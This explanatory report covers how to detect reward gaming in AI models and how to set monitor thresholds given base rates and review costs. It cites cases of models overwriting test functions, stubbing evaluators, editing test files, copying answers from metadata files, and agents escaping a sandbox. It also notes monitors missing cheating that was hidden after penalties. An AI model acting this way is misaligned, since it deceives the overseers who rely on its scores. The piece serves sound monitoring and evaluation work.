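# Choosing and calibrating detectors of reward gaming when review is costly

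## What reward gaming is and what a detector decides

Reward gaming is when an AI model gets a high score from a reward or a test without doing the intended task. Most papers call it reward hacking, and some call it specification gaming. Automatic scoring creates the opportunity for it. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training therefore reinforces any trick that scores as well as a real solution. Developers also use automatic scores to measure what finished models can do, and the same tricks make those measurements inaccurate. Developers run detectors to find gaming. A detector gives each attempt a suspicion score, and people then read the most suspicious attempts. Skilled review is expensive, so the choice of detector matters, as does the suspicion score at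 which an attempt gets reviewed.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) give a simple example of reward gaming. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on LeetCode programming problems. The prompt mentioned that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the code. An answer earned 3 points for passing the tests and half a point for compiling. The loophole was that an answer could define its own `run_tests()`, which then replaced the real one. If that definition was just a bare `return`, the answer passed whatever the rest of its code did. Nobody told the model to cheat, but every unmonitored training run on the standard problem set ended in gaming.

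Qwen3-4B wrote a single response and had no tools. Agents, models that run commands and edit files over many steps, have more ways to game a reward. METR, a non-profit that tests the capabilities of AI models, describes one case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 was asked to solve programming-contest problems and replaced the evaluator with a stub that always reported success. Gaming also occurs in tasks unrelated to code. *RH-Detect*, a benchmark for detectors by Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), includes a recommendation letter that a model stuffed with superlatives because part of the score counted positive words.

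### Gaming, honest failure and the cases in between

Wong and colleagues sort answers by whether they redefine `run_tests()` and whether they pass the real tests. An answer is gaming if it redefines the function and passes its own version but fails the real one. If it leaves the function alone and fails the real tests, it is an honest failure, not gaming, and rightly scores badly. A few answers redefine the function and fail even their own tests, and others redefine it even though their solution is correct.

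How a definition treats these in-between cases can change how much gaming there is to find. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) defines gaming by the act, so a run counts if the agent hardcodes an answer or edits the test files, regardless of the quality of its solution. (Reading the test files without editing them does not count.) Gomez gave eight models problems with defective tests, most of which rejected valid answers. The agent edited the test files in 95 runs. An independent check found the solution correct in 70 of these, and only 10 had a wrong solution that passed the edited tests. The other 15 were wrong solutions that the tests still caught, or runs that the audit could not settle. If a detector flagged all 95 runs, every flag would be correct under the act-based definition, but most would be wrong under a definition based on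 the outcome. Gomez prefers the act-based definition because it avoids later disputes about correctness. That is a fair reason, but anyone comparing two published gaming rates has to check which definition each one uses.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a stricter standard. It counts a submission as a confirmed hack only if the submission contains a known exploit, passes an evaluator that the exploit can fool, and fails a hardened evaluator. The standard requires both the exploit code and the evaluator results because the code might never run, and the hardened evaluator might reject a submission for an unrelated reason. However, it covers only exploits that somebody has already catalogued.

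Intent is also sometimes hard to judge. On one task, o3 kept trying to read answer files that did not exist, and METR counted this as gaming, though it was unsure the label fit. On another, models used operations that the instructions had forbidden. METR left that task out of its count because it could not tell whether the models had learned a trick or forgotten the instruction. Intent was clear in other cases. After o3 produced one blatant plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

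A detector usually judges an *episode*, which is one complete attempt by a model at one task, including its reasoning, actions and result. Every episode is either gamed or honest, and failures count as honest.

### What a detector reads

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called *activations*. These intermediate results can contain information that never appears in the output. Customers who only send requests to the model cannot record its activations, because that requires running the model themselves.

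A *chain of thought* is the reasoning that many recent models write out in ordinary language before and between their actions. Sometimes it contains an explicit plan to game the reward. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reproduces a case in which an agent had to make a code repository pass its tests. In its chain of thought, the agent proposed a function that would skip every test, and in its next action it added that function to the test configuration. Other models' reasoning is harder to read (METR found o3's terse and often not in full sentences, though still legible), and some models write none. Qwen3-4B had its chain of thought switched off in the experiment above, so a detector there could read only the answer or the activations behind it.

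A *probe* is a small classifier that computes a number from activations. It learns from examples labelled gamed or honest, and in the simplest design it is a weighted sum of the activations. The probe that Wong and colleagues used returns only a score between 0 and 1, so a reviewer can't tell from it where to look in a flagged episode.

A *text monitor* is a second language model that reads the transcript of an episode and scores it. Quan and colleagues gave theirs the task prompt, the response and any tool calls, in order, with a fixed instruction to classify the response and return its reasoning and a probability from 0 to 100. A text monitor that also receives the chain of thought is a *reasoning monitor*. A monitor's input limits what it can catch. The language model that judged submissions for Gomez received only the final code, so it could not detect edits to the test files, and she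 needed a separate program to compare the files before and after each run.

### From a score to a flag

Probes and text monitors both produce a *score*. Episodes that score at or above a chosen *threshold* get a *flag*, which is the decision to send an episode for review or act on it in some other way. The choice of threshold can greatly change how much misbehaviour is counted in the same set of episodes. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that repair computer systems, applies two thresholds to a suspicion score from 0 to 1. At 0.3 and above, it counts a broad class of undesirable behaviour, such as probing for solution files, most of which did not affect the outcome. At 0.85 and above, the typical case is an agent with a deliberate strategy for passing the checks instead of properly repairing the system.

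Once the threshold is fixed, each episode has one of four outcomes. The table gives invented counts for a test on 1,000 labelled episodes.

| | Gamed episodes (100) | Honest episodes (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (125) | 80 true positives | 45 false positives |
| Not flagged (875) | 20 false negatives | 855 true negatives |

Four rates follow from these counts:

- The *base rate* is the share of all episodes that are gamed: 100 out of 1,000, or 10%.
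- *Recall*, also called the true positive rate, is the share of gamed episodes that the detector flags: 80 out of 100, or 80%.
- The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of honest episodes that it flags: 45 out of 900, or 5%.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged episodes that are gamed: 80 out of 125, or 64%.

The FPR is the share of honest episodes that are flagged, but people often confuse it with the share of flags that are wrong. In the table the FPR is 5%, yet 36% of the flags are false alarms. Recall and FPR each depend on only one column of the table, so they don't change if gaming becomes rarer while the episodes of each kind remain similar. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on both columns and falls with the base rate, by an amount that Bayes' rule gives exactly.

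Lowering the threshold catches more gaming and also flags more honest work. The *ROC curve* draws this trade-off by plotting recall against FPR at every possible threshold. A detector that guesses traces the diagonal, and a good one climbs steeply near the left edge, where the FPR is still close to zero. The area under the curve, the *AUROC*, equals the probability that a random gamed episode scores above a random honest one, with ties counting half:

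$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{gamed}} > s_{\text{honest}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{gamed}} = s_{\text{honest}})$$

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

The AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to running one. In the tests by Quan and colleagues, on about 5,000 responses, the best of six language models reached an AUROC of 0.962 and the weakest, GPT-5 Nano, reached 0.817. At a common threshold of 0.5, GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3% of the honest responses, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged 2.2%. Part of that gap comes from GPT-5 Nano's worse ranking, and part from its generally high scores. A higher threshold would partly correct for the high scores, but the AUROC does not reflect them, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. The AUROC also includes performance at every threshold,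 even those at which the detector would flag half of all honest responses.

Developers usually choose a tolerable false positive rate, then find the threshold that produces it on a *calibration set* of labelled episodes held back from training for this purpose. Wong and colleagues aimed for 5% with both their probe and their text monitor. The probe's continuous score also let them choose 1% or 10%. The text monitor returned only whole numbers up to 10, so they had only a few rates to choose from, including 2.1% and 3.5% but nothing in between.

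### What a flag is for

How low the FPR should be depends on what happens after a run is flagged. The most familiar use is human review, where a false positive wastes a reader's time and a miss leaves the gaming undiscovered. METR says its detectors for o3 have a very high FPR, which it tolerates because they only narrow the runs to a small set that people then read. In a pilot with OpenAI, METR used no threshold. A text monitor scored 2,752 past requests to o3, and METR reviewed the 15 highest-scoring ones and 10 drawn at random from the rest. The random draw is a sensible precaution because reviewing only the highest-scoring requests wouldn't reveal what the monitor missed.

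A flag can also block an action before it happens. The best-documented example concerns dangerous actions by coding agents, such as deleting shared files, rather than reward gaming. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a classifier that blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 and missed 17% of dangerous ones in a sample of only 52. A missed action can be irreversible, but a false positive does little harm in this design because, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and usually finds a safer way to proceed. If each false positive ended the session, the same 0.4% rate would be a serious nuisance in long tasks.

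During training, developers can subtract a penalty from a flagged episode's reward or drop the episode from the training data. Detector errors then change what the model learns. Penalising a false positive discourages an honest solution, while a missed case of gaming is rewarded and becomes more likely. Errors that follow a pattern are worse than random ones because the model can learn the pattern. OpenAI found that after it penalised a model for suspicious reasoning, the model cheated less often, but the monitor caught almost none of the remaining cheating.

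The remaining use is to correct an evaluation score, where a few flags can change the result a lot. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which it succeeds half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours with detected cheating attempts marked as failures (METR's standard method), 71 hours with them discarded, and over 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. A miss makes the model look stronger than it is, while a false positive turns a real success into a failure and makes the model look weaker, which may well be the worse mistake when the evaluation is meant to warn of dangerous capabilities.

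### An invented example

Suppose a laboratory collects 100,000 episodes a week from a model in training, and one in 100 is gamed, so 1,000 are gamed and 99,000 are honest. Its reviewers can read 500 episodes a week, which is their *review budget*. These figures are invented. Suppose also that reviewers always reach the right verdict. This assumption is generous, because METR found some cases that took familiarity with the task and careful reading of the code to recognize.

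A base rate of 1% is plausible. METR found gaming in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and thought it might have missed some. But the rate varies with the tasks, and gaming was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which the model could often see the whole scoring function. The 23.6% that Gomez measured before any intervention is even less representative of ordinary work, because she picked the problems for their defective tests and kept only models that gamed them often enough to study.

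The reviewers in the example can read one episode in 200. Even a detector that made no errors would flag 1,000 episodes a week, twice as many as they can read.

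## Why rare gaming produces mostly false alarms

A real detector misses some gamed episodes and flags some honest ones. Suppose the laboratory's detector has a recall of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, the rate that Wong and colleagues aimed for. Each week it flags 900 of the 1,000 gamed episodes and 4,950 of the 99,000 honest ones. The reviewers receive 5,850 flags, nearly twelve times what they can read, and only about 15% of those flags are correct.

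This is a decent detector, eighteen times as likely to flag a gamed episode as an honest one. But there are ninety-nine honest episodes for every gamed one, so even though it flags nearly all of the gamed episodes and only a small share of the honest ones, most of the episodes it flags are honest.

Bayes' rule gives the precision for any combination of rates. Write $\pi$ for the base rate, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the FPR. The share of all episodes that are gamed and draw a flag is $\pi r$, and the share that are honest and draw one is $(1-\pi)f$, so

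$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

The same rule is easier to use in the form of odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{r}{f}$$

The first factor on the right depends only on how common gaming is, and $r/f$ depends only on the detector and its threshold. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 99 and the detector multiplies them by 18, giving odds of 18 to 99, or a probability of about 15%.

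If only 1 episode in 1,000 is gamed, the same detector produces 90 true flags and 4,995 false ones, and its precision falls to about 2%. The weekly number of flags falls only from 5,850 to 5,085, although there is a tenth as much gaming. A raw flag count is therefore a poor guide to the base rate unless someone corrects it for both false flags and missed gaming.

A detector with 15% precision can still be useful. Reviewers would find about 77 gamed episodes by reading 500 randomly chosen flagged episodes, compared with about 5 by reading 500 chosen at random from all episodes. Whether the 77 finds justify reading 423 false alarms depends on how much effort each review takes and how valuable each find is.

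### How low the false positive rate has to be

Solving the formula for $f$ gives the highest FPR that still allows a chosen precision $p$:

$$f = r \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{1-p}{p}$$

For a precision of 50%, the last factor equals 1. With recall still at 0.90, the FPR can be at most about 0.9% when 1 episode in 100 is gamed, and about 0.09% when 1 in 1,000 is. A precision of 90% requires FPRs one-ninth as high, about 0.1% and 0.01%. As a rule of thumb, for half the flags to be correct, the FPR has to be about as low as the base rate.

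Better recall does little to improve precision. A detector that caught every gamed episode in the first example, still with an FPR of 5%, would have a precision of 17%. Halving the FPR and leaving recall at 0.90 would raise precision to 27%. In practice, the stricter threshold would also lower recall somewhat. If recall dropped to 0.50, the FPR would have to fall to 0.5%, rather than 0.9%, for half the flags to be correct. Both of these FPRs are in the leftmost hundredth of the ROC curve, which contributes almost nothing to the AUROC.

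### The argument from intrusion detection

Computer-security researchers did the same arithmetic long before anyone applied it to language models. An intrusion detection system scans a computer network's logs for signs of an attack. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes a hypothetical small installation with a couple of dozen users and one security officer. Its computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. One or two attempted intrusions happen daily, and each affects about 10 records. With two intrusions, about 20 of the million records come from intrusions, a base rate of 1 in 50,000. Axelsson presents these figures as reasonable assumptions and says future work should measure them.

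He then groups the records in tens, which makes 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. An FPR of 1 in 1,000 produces 100 false alarms a day against at most two real ones, so about 2% of alarms are correct. At 1 in 100,000 there is one false alarm a day, and 66% of alarms are correct if the system catches every intrusion, or 58% if it catches only 70% of them. Missing 30% of intrusions therefore lowers precision by eight points, while cutting the FPR a hundredfold raises it from about 2% to 66%. Axelsson concludes that the ability to suppress false alarms, rather than the ability to recognise attacks, limits what these systems can do. When he compared published detectors with his target, those that flagged unusual behaviour had FPRs at least ten times too high, while some that matched known attack patterns came close.

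Axelsson set his target of at least 50% because he believed that if precision were low, the officer would learn to ignore every alarm, even when there were few enough to investigate them all. He had no experiments on intrusion alarms, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most operators would have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false. That seems right for an officer with other duties, but it applies less obviously to METR's reviewers, who expect most of what they read to be honest and read it anyway.

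Two decades later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complained that researchers still had no clear idea of what a low false-alarm rate was. Most of the machine-learning detectors he reviewed had rates of around 1 in 100, and a rare exception reached 1 in 1,000. He considered a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, a volume reported in 2011. That is about 120 million packets (the small units in which networks carry data) an hour. If 0.37% of packets set off a false alarm, the network produces about 443,000 false alarms an hour. An analyst can review 12 alerts an hour, so the network would need about 37,000 analysts on duty at any time.

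The staffing figure depends heavily on counting packets. Erbacher says that the problem is milder for whole sessions, and that only the order of magnitude matters. The same 0.37% rate, hopeless for packets, would be respectable in the invented laboratory. Applied to 99,000 honest episodes, it would produce 366 false flags a week, and with a recall of 0.90, about 71% of all flags would be correct. Judging whether an FPR is low therefore requires knowing the volume and the base rate.

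Erbacher also found that papers define "false alarm rate" differently. Some use it for the FPR, others for the share of alarms that are wrong, and a few for the share of attacks missed. Precision measured on test data can also be misleading. In one test set he cites, 40% of the samples were attacks. The laboratory's detector would have a precision of 92% on data with that mix, compared with 15% on the laboratory's own episodes.

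The same arithmetic applies to reward gaming, but one difference is that developers have more control over the unit of flagging. If a gamed episode contains 200 actions and only one is the exploit, the base rate is 200 times lower for a detector that flags single actions than for one that flags episodes, even before counting honest episodes.

Honest cases also differ in how easily a monitor mistakes them for gaming. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, argues that honest failures are the hardest, because they can leave the same gap between score and real progress as an exploit, and that they are far more common than exploits. He tested a small text monitor on episodes in which an agent had to reconcile delivery records and could inflate its own completion score. With one prompt, the monitor caught 13 of 14 attempted exploits but also flagged 20 of 35 honest failures. There were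 too few episodes for the exact rates to mean much, but the result suggests that a laboratory's overall FPR will depend on how often its model fails, and that an FPR measured mostly on honest successes may be too low.

Intrusion detection and reward gaming differ most in their base rates. Axelsson remarks that if 30% or more of activity were intrusive, the installation would have a serious problem. Researchers have measured rates like that several times in reward gaming.

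### How common gaming is

The highest rates come from tasks with a planted shortcut. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven coding agents small prediction problems on synthetic tables and told them to get the best score on a public test set. In one problem, the training and test data came from the same users or devices, so an agent could look up a user's past results instead of learning to predict them. This would inflate the public score but fail on a hidden test set with new users. Another problem had near-copies of the test rows in the training data. In a third, the labels were coin flips, so any real gain had to come from fitting the public labels.

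Two language models judged each run with access to the hidden-test scores, and on average they classified 57.1% of runs as gaming. The rate was 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, though more than half of Kimi's runs logged no experiments. It was 82.5% on the problem with shared users and 16.3% on the coin flips. An explicit warning against such shortcuts lowered the average only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

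The definition of gaming matters too. Under the judges' instructions, a submission also counted as gaming if ordinary optimisation, with no deliberate exploit, had produced a score that did not hold up on the hidden data. But an agent that read the forbidden test labels while exploring did not count if its final submission did not use them.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks, such as finding particular entries in a large service log, and planted no exploits. The workspace was arranged like those of public benchmarks, with grading scripts and metadata within the agent's reach. An honest solution to the log task took about eight tool calls, but in one run o3 found a metadata file containing the answers and copied them out in two calls. Thaman applied fixed rules to the command logs to identify such exploits. He checked 50 of the flagged runs and disagreed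 with the rules on three.

Gaming rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning directly from its base model. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but a different kind of later training, gamed 0.6% of the time. The two Claude models could still game occasionally, since their confidence intervals reach as high as 1.3%. On harder versions of the tasks, which had the same loopholes but took more work to complete honestly, the Claude models gamed 1.8% and 1.2% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero gamed 22.3% of the time.

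Thaman also closed some of the loopholes by restricting which files the agent could read and protecting the grading code, among other changes. Across all models and tasks, the gaming rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, with no measurable loss of honest performance. But a flag is less likely to be correct when gaming is rarer. A detector with a recall of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 would have a precision of 56% before the changes and 13% after them. The remaining gaming may also be harder to detect.

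The next table applies the same detector to several measured rates of gaming. Recall and FPR would differ between settings, but the table holds them constant, so the last column shows only the effect of the base rate.

| Setting | Measured gaming rate | Precision at recall 0.90, FPR 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues, all runs | 57.1% | 96% |
| Thaman, DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 74% |
| Thaman, average before repairs | 6.5% | 56% |
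| Thaman, average after repairs | 0.8% | 13% |
| METR, o3 on HCAST | 0.7% | 11% |

The kind of task can matter as much as the model. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports one session for each of 17 models on each of 38 tasks, with no instruction to game. Models gamed 30.5% of the sessions on research-pipeline tasks and 2.9% of those on more specific tasks. At those rates, the detector in the table would have a precision of 89% on the research-pipeline tasks and 35% on the more specific ones. If a laboratory uses one threshold for both kinds of task, the average precision will be too low for the first kind and too high for the second.

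Gaming also comes in clusters. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes agents that played a series of games and remembered earlier ones. Models often needed several games to discover the exploit, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. Two of the five models never used it in that set-up. Gaming could therefore go from almost absent to common within one training run, and an average over many runs would hide the change.

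### Why benchmarks cannot supply the base rate

The base rate of gaming is roughly the share of tasks with an exploitable flaw multiplied by the share of those in which the model exploits it. BAITBENCH puts a shortcut in every task, which fixes the first factor at 1 and measures the second. This is a sensible way to study how a model behaves under temptation, but it does not measure how often a laboratory's own tasks contain a shortcut. If 1 task in 50 did, and agents took it 57% of the time, the base rate would be about 1.1%. If 1 in 1,000 did, the base rate would be 0.06%, and only about one in a hundred of the example detector's flags would be correct.

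In the pilot work for BAITBENCH, the amount of cheating varied widely with the setting. Prasad and colleagues first ran five agents on *autoresearch*, an open-source project in which agents try to improve the training of a small language model. They planted no shortcuts and saw no clear cheating, even after telling the agents that a funding demonstration depended on the results. They also tried PostTrainBench, in which an agent fine-tunes a small model to do well on a test. Agents cheated in none of the four runs they list with the original rules, but in four of five after the researchers removed the rules against specific cheats. These samples are very small, and the runs differed in length and in the model being trained. But the researchers moved to the tabular tasks partly because the open-ended ones gave agents too many legitimate things to do, so the 57% comes from tasks chosen for their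 ability to elicit gaming.

Thaman's rates are closer to ordinary practice because he copied the way public benchmarks arrange their files, but they still describe environments whose loopholes were mostly removed by one round of repairs. Data from actual training would be more relevant, and *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, comes closer to that. It reports that an agent searched for existing solutions in 4.32% of its attempts on training tasks, after the developers had already closed the obvious leaks. Those attempts passed the tests 72% of the time, about 12 percentage points above average. Searching for an existing solution is a sign of shortcut-seeking, but not every such attempt is a confirmed case of gaming.

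Benchmarks can also understate a problem. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a long-running model exposed failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. These failures were unwanted actions in general, not reward gaming in particular. OpenAI concluded that evaluations should match the kinds and lengths of task that occur in real use. For the same reason, a laboratory has to estimate its base rate of reward gaming by reading a sample of its own episodes.

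### What OpenAI's alert counts reveal

The best-known figures from real use come from a monitor that OpenAI runs on its own coding agents. The monitor looks for many kinds of misaligned behaviour, so its counts don't measure reward gaming specifically. According to a report by the technology news site IT Brief UK on OpenAI's March 2026 disclosure, the monitor had covered tens of millions of coding trajectories in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, and many of these were deliberate tests by OpenAI. No real conversation reached the highest severity level.

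The moderate-alert rate is 1 in 10,000 if "tens of millions" means 10 million, or 1 in 50,000 if it means 50 million. Both rates are approximate because the report counts alerts in conversations and volume in trajectories. Over five months, 1,000 alerts is fewer than 50 a week, which a small team can read.

Even if every alert had been wrong, the alert rate means that the FPR at that severity could hardly have exceeded 1 in 10,000, far below the 5% in the laboratory example. But the alert rate doesn't set a minimum for recall. The share of episodes flagged is $\pi r + (1-\pi)f$, and very different values of $\pi$ and $r$ give the same total. Suppose that 500 of the alerts were genuine and that there were 10 million trajectories. With the same number of alerts, the monitor would have caught all the misbehaviour if those 500 were the only cases, but only 1% of it if there were 50,000 cases,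 or 1 in 200 trajectories.

OpenAI also offered some evidence on recall. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others that people might have missed. This suggests that the monitor catches behaviour blatant enough for a busy engineer to notice, but it is much weaker evidence about quiet cases, which both the engineer and the monitor could overlook. The share of deliberate tests that set off an alert could also give a recall figure, but only for behaviour that the testers had thought of.

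In October 2026 OpenAI described a larger system, which now covers all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations as well as internal coding work, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When OpenAI replayed the records of an earlier incident in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached the platform. In September it also caught a live case within 15 minutes, when a model in training reached the open internet. Catching two serious and visible incidents is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about how often the system misses a model that quietly games a test.

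In the new design, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, activation probes screen some of the traffic first, and a random 5% of what they let through still gets further review. Frontier training runs and internal coding traffic skip the probes and go straight to a reviewing model. Like METR's random draw, the 5% sample can reveal cases the probes missed, provided that the reviewing model detects them.

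But this estimate is rough when gaming is rare. In the laboratory example, the detector leaves 94,150 episodes unflagged each week, and 100 of them are gamed. A 5% sample would contain about 5 gamed episodes. It could easily contain 2 or 9 by chance, and the laboratory would then estimate the detector's recall at 96% or 83%.

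## Where the cost of review puts the threshold

Bayes' rule gives the share of flags that will be correct. Whether that share is high enough depends on how much a review costs and how much a catch is worth. Suppose, using invented figures, that a review costs the laboratory \$50 in staff time and that catching a gamed episode saves \$2,000, for instance by keeping a bad reward out of training. If an episode has a probability $q$ of being gamed, reviewing it saves $2{,}000q$ dollars on average and costs \$50 whatever the reviewer finds, so the review is worthwhile when $q$ is above 50/2,000, or 2.5%. At exactly 2.5%, the laboratory breaks even, with reviewers reading an average of 39 honest episodes for every gamed one.

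For any review cost $c$ and any saving $B$, the rule is to review when

$$q > \frac{c}{B}$$

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the threshold for any yes-or-no decision from the costs of its four possible outcomes. For reviews, the costs are these:

| | Episode is gamed | Episode is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Review it | $c$ | $c$ |
| Leave it | $B$ | 0 |

Reviewing costs $c$ in either case and leaving the episode unreviewed costs $qB$ on average, which gives the rule above. Elkan warns that people often fill in such tables wrongly because they measure different cells against different baselines. In the cost table for a well-known set of German credit data, refusing a good customer costs the bank 1 and refusing a bad one costs 0. But the bank lends nothing in either case, so the two costs should be equal. The same mistake here would be to treat the review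 of a gamed episode as free because it was the right decision. The threshold would then be $c/(B+c)$, which is nearly the same when $B$ is \$2,000 but would be 20% instead of 25% if $B$ were \$200.

The threshold also depends on the stakes of each case. Elkan illustrates this with a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains \$20, refusing a legitimate one loses \$20 in customer goodwill, approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a \$50 payment if the probability of fraud is above 23%, but a \$1,000 payment if it is above about 4%, which means refusing some large payments that are probably legitimate.

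### The same rule on the ROC curve

A detector's score is usually not a probability, so the laboratory also needs the rule in terms of recall and FPR. With $\pi$ for the base rate, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the FPR, the average net saving per episode is

$$V = \pi r (B - c) - (1-\pi) f c$$

Each gamed episode that reviewers catch brings in $B - c$, and each honest one they read costs $c$. Lowering the threshold a little raises both recall and FPR. This is worthwhile until the extra catches only just pay for the extra false alarms, which happens where the slope of the ROC curve is

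$$\frac{dr}{df} = \frac{(1-\pi)\,c}{\pi\,(B-c)}$$

With a base rate of 1%, the slope is $(0.99 \times 50)/(0.01 \times 1{,}950)$, or about 2.5. At that point, flagging another 0.1% of the honest episodes would catch roughly another 0.25% of the gamed ones.

The slope and the break-even probability describe the same threshold. The slope at a given score is how many times more likely a gamed episode is to get that score than an honest one. The odds of gaming start at 1 to 99, and multiplying them by the slope of 2.54 gives 1 to 39, which is a probability of 2.5%. It is a coincidence that the slope and the percentage are both about 2.5.

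Finding the best threshold requires knowing the shape of the curve. Suppose the scores of honest and gamed episodes follow two normal distributions of equal width, spaced so that an FPR of 5% gives a recall of 90%, as in the earlier example. The best threshold then has an FPR of 3.7% and a recall of 87%. It produces about 4,580 flags a week, of which 19% are correct.

That 19% is an average over all flagged episodes, including many that are almost certainly gamed. The lowest-scoring flagged episode has only a 2.5% chance of being gamed, and every episode below it has less. Whether to lower the threshold depends on the chance that the next episode below it is gamed, so a precision well above the break-even probability doesn't mean that the laboratory should lower it.

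If a detector returns a probability, that probability depends on the share of gamed episodes in its training data. Elkan shows how to correct for a different base rate, provided that the kinds of gamed episodes and the kinds of honest episodes stay the same. The correction multiplies the detector's odds by the new base-rate odds and divides them by the old ones. For a detector trained on equal numbers of gamed and honest episodes, a reported probability of 72% corresponds to 2.5% in the laboratory, so the threshold should be set at 72%. Some classifiers rank cases well but give probabilities that are too extreme, and Elkan recommends finding the threshold for those by experiment. The same caution applies to a text monitor that gives a score from 0 to 100.

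### When reviewers can't read everything worth reading

The best threshold produces 4,580 flags a week, but the laboratory's reviewers can read only 500. They should rank the episodes by probability of gaming and start from the top. In the bell-curve example, the top 500 contain about 416 gamed episodes, compared with about 77 in 500 flags picked at random above the 5% threshold. A real detector may do worse, because this result depends on how well the detector separates gamed episodes from the rest at the very highest scores, where the bell curves are least trustworthy.

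The 500th episode in this ranking has a 58% chance of being gamed, so reviewing one more would gain about \$1,100 after its cost. If the reviewers could read about 870 a week, the last one would have a 30% chance of being gamed. One more review would then save \$600 on average and cost \$50, a gain of \$550. It would be worthwhile for the laboratory to pay up to \$600 for that review, in overtime or to a contractor. The gain reaches zero at about 4,580 reviews, so a budget beyond that would bring no further benefit.

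When the stakes differ, episodes should be ranked by expected loss, which is the probability of a problem times the loss it would cause. An episode with a 10% chance of hiding a \$20,000 problem has an expected loss of \$2,000 and should come before one with a 60% chance of hiding a \$2,000 problem, whose expected loss is \$1,200. If some episodes take much longer to read than others, it is better to rank them by expected loss per hour of review.

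Banks have long worked under this kind of limit. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a system modelled on one that the research team's industrial partner, the payments company Worldline, runs every day. A classifier scores payments that have already gone through, and investigators phone the cardholders behind the most suspicious ones. The paper defines the alerts as the $k$ riskiest payments of the day, where $k$ is the number that investigators can check, and judges the classifier by the share of those $k$ that turn out to be fraud. It criticises AUROC and cost-based measures for ignoring how few alerts investigators can check.

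Precision among the top $k$ is a sensible measure for a laboratory with a fixed review budget. If $k$ and the number of gamed episodes are both fixed, the detector with the highest precision also has the highest recall. But the measure counts a trivial case the same as a serious one, and it doesn't show whether $k$ should be larger. It also needs adapting for live use. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues note that real systems raise alerts as payments arrive and can't wait to rank the whole day's traffic. A laboratory that flags episodes as they arrive would set a score threshold that produces about $k$ flags and adjust it as the volume changes.

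After confirming a card fraud, investigators typically check all the recent payments on that card, including ones that raised no alert. Reviewers of gaming could do something similar. Once they have confirmed that a model gamed a task, they could check other attempts at the same task, whatever their scores, because those attempts are much more likely than average to be gamed.

### Three ways to set a threshold

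A laboratory could set the threshold by fixing the FPR, fixing the number of reviews or minimising the expected cost. The next table compares these rules for 100,000 episodes a week with the same bell curves and costs, first with 1 episode in 100 gamed and then with 1 in 1,000.

| Rule | Flags a week (1 in 100) | Net saving | Flags a week (1 in 1,000) | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR fixed at 5% | 5,850 | \$1.51 million | 5,085 | −\$74,000 |
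| 500 reviews | 500 | \$807,000 | 500 | \$99,000 |
| Lowest expected cost | 4,580 | \$1.52 million | 570 | \$99,000 |

When 1 episode in 100 is gamed, an FPR of 5% is nearly ideal, and the budget of 500 reviews gives up almost half of the possible saving. With the same detector but gaming ten times rarer, the budget is about right and the fixed FPR loses money. A fixed FPR keeps the same score threshold however common gaming is. As gaming becomes rarer, the lowest-cost rule raises the threshold, but a fixed number of reviews lowers it, because fewer episodes score highly and reviewers have to go further down the ranking to reach 500.

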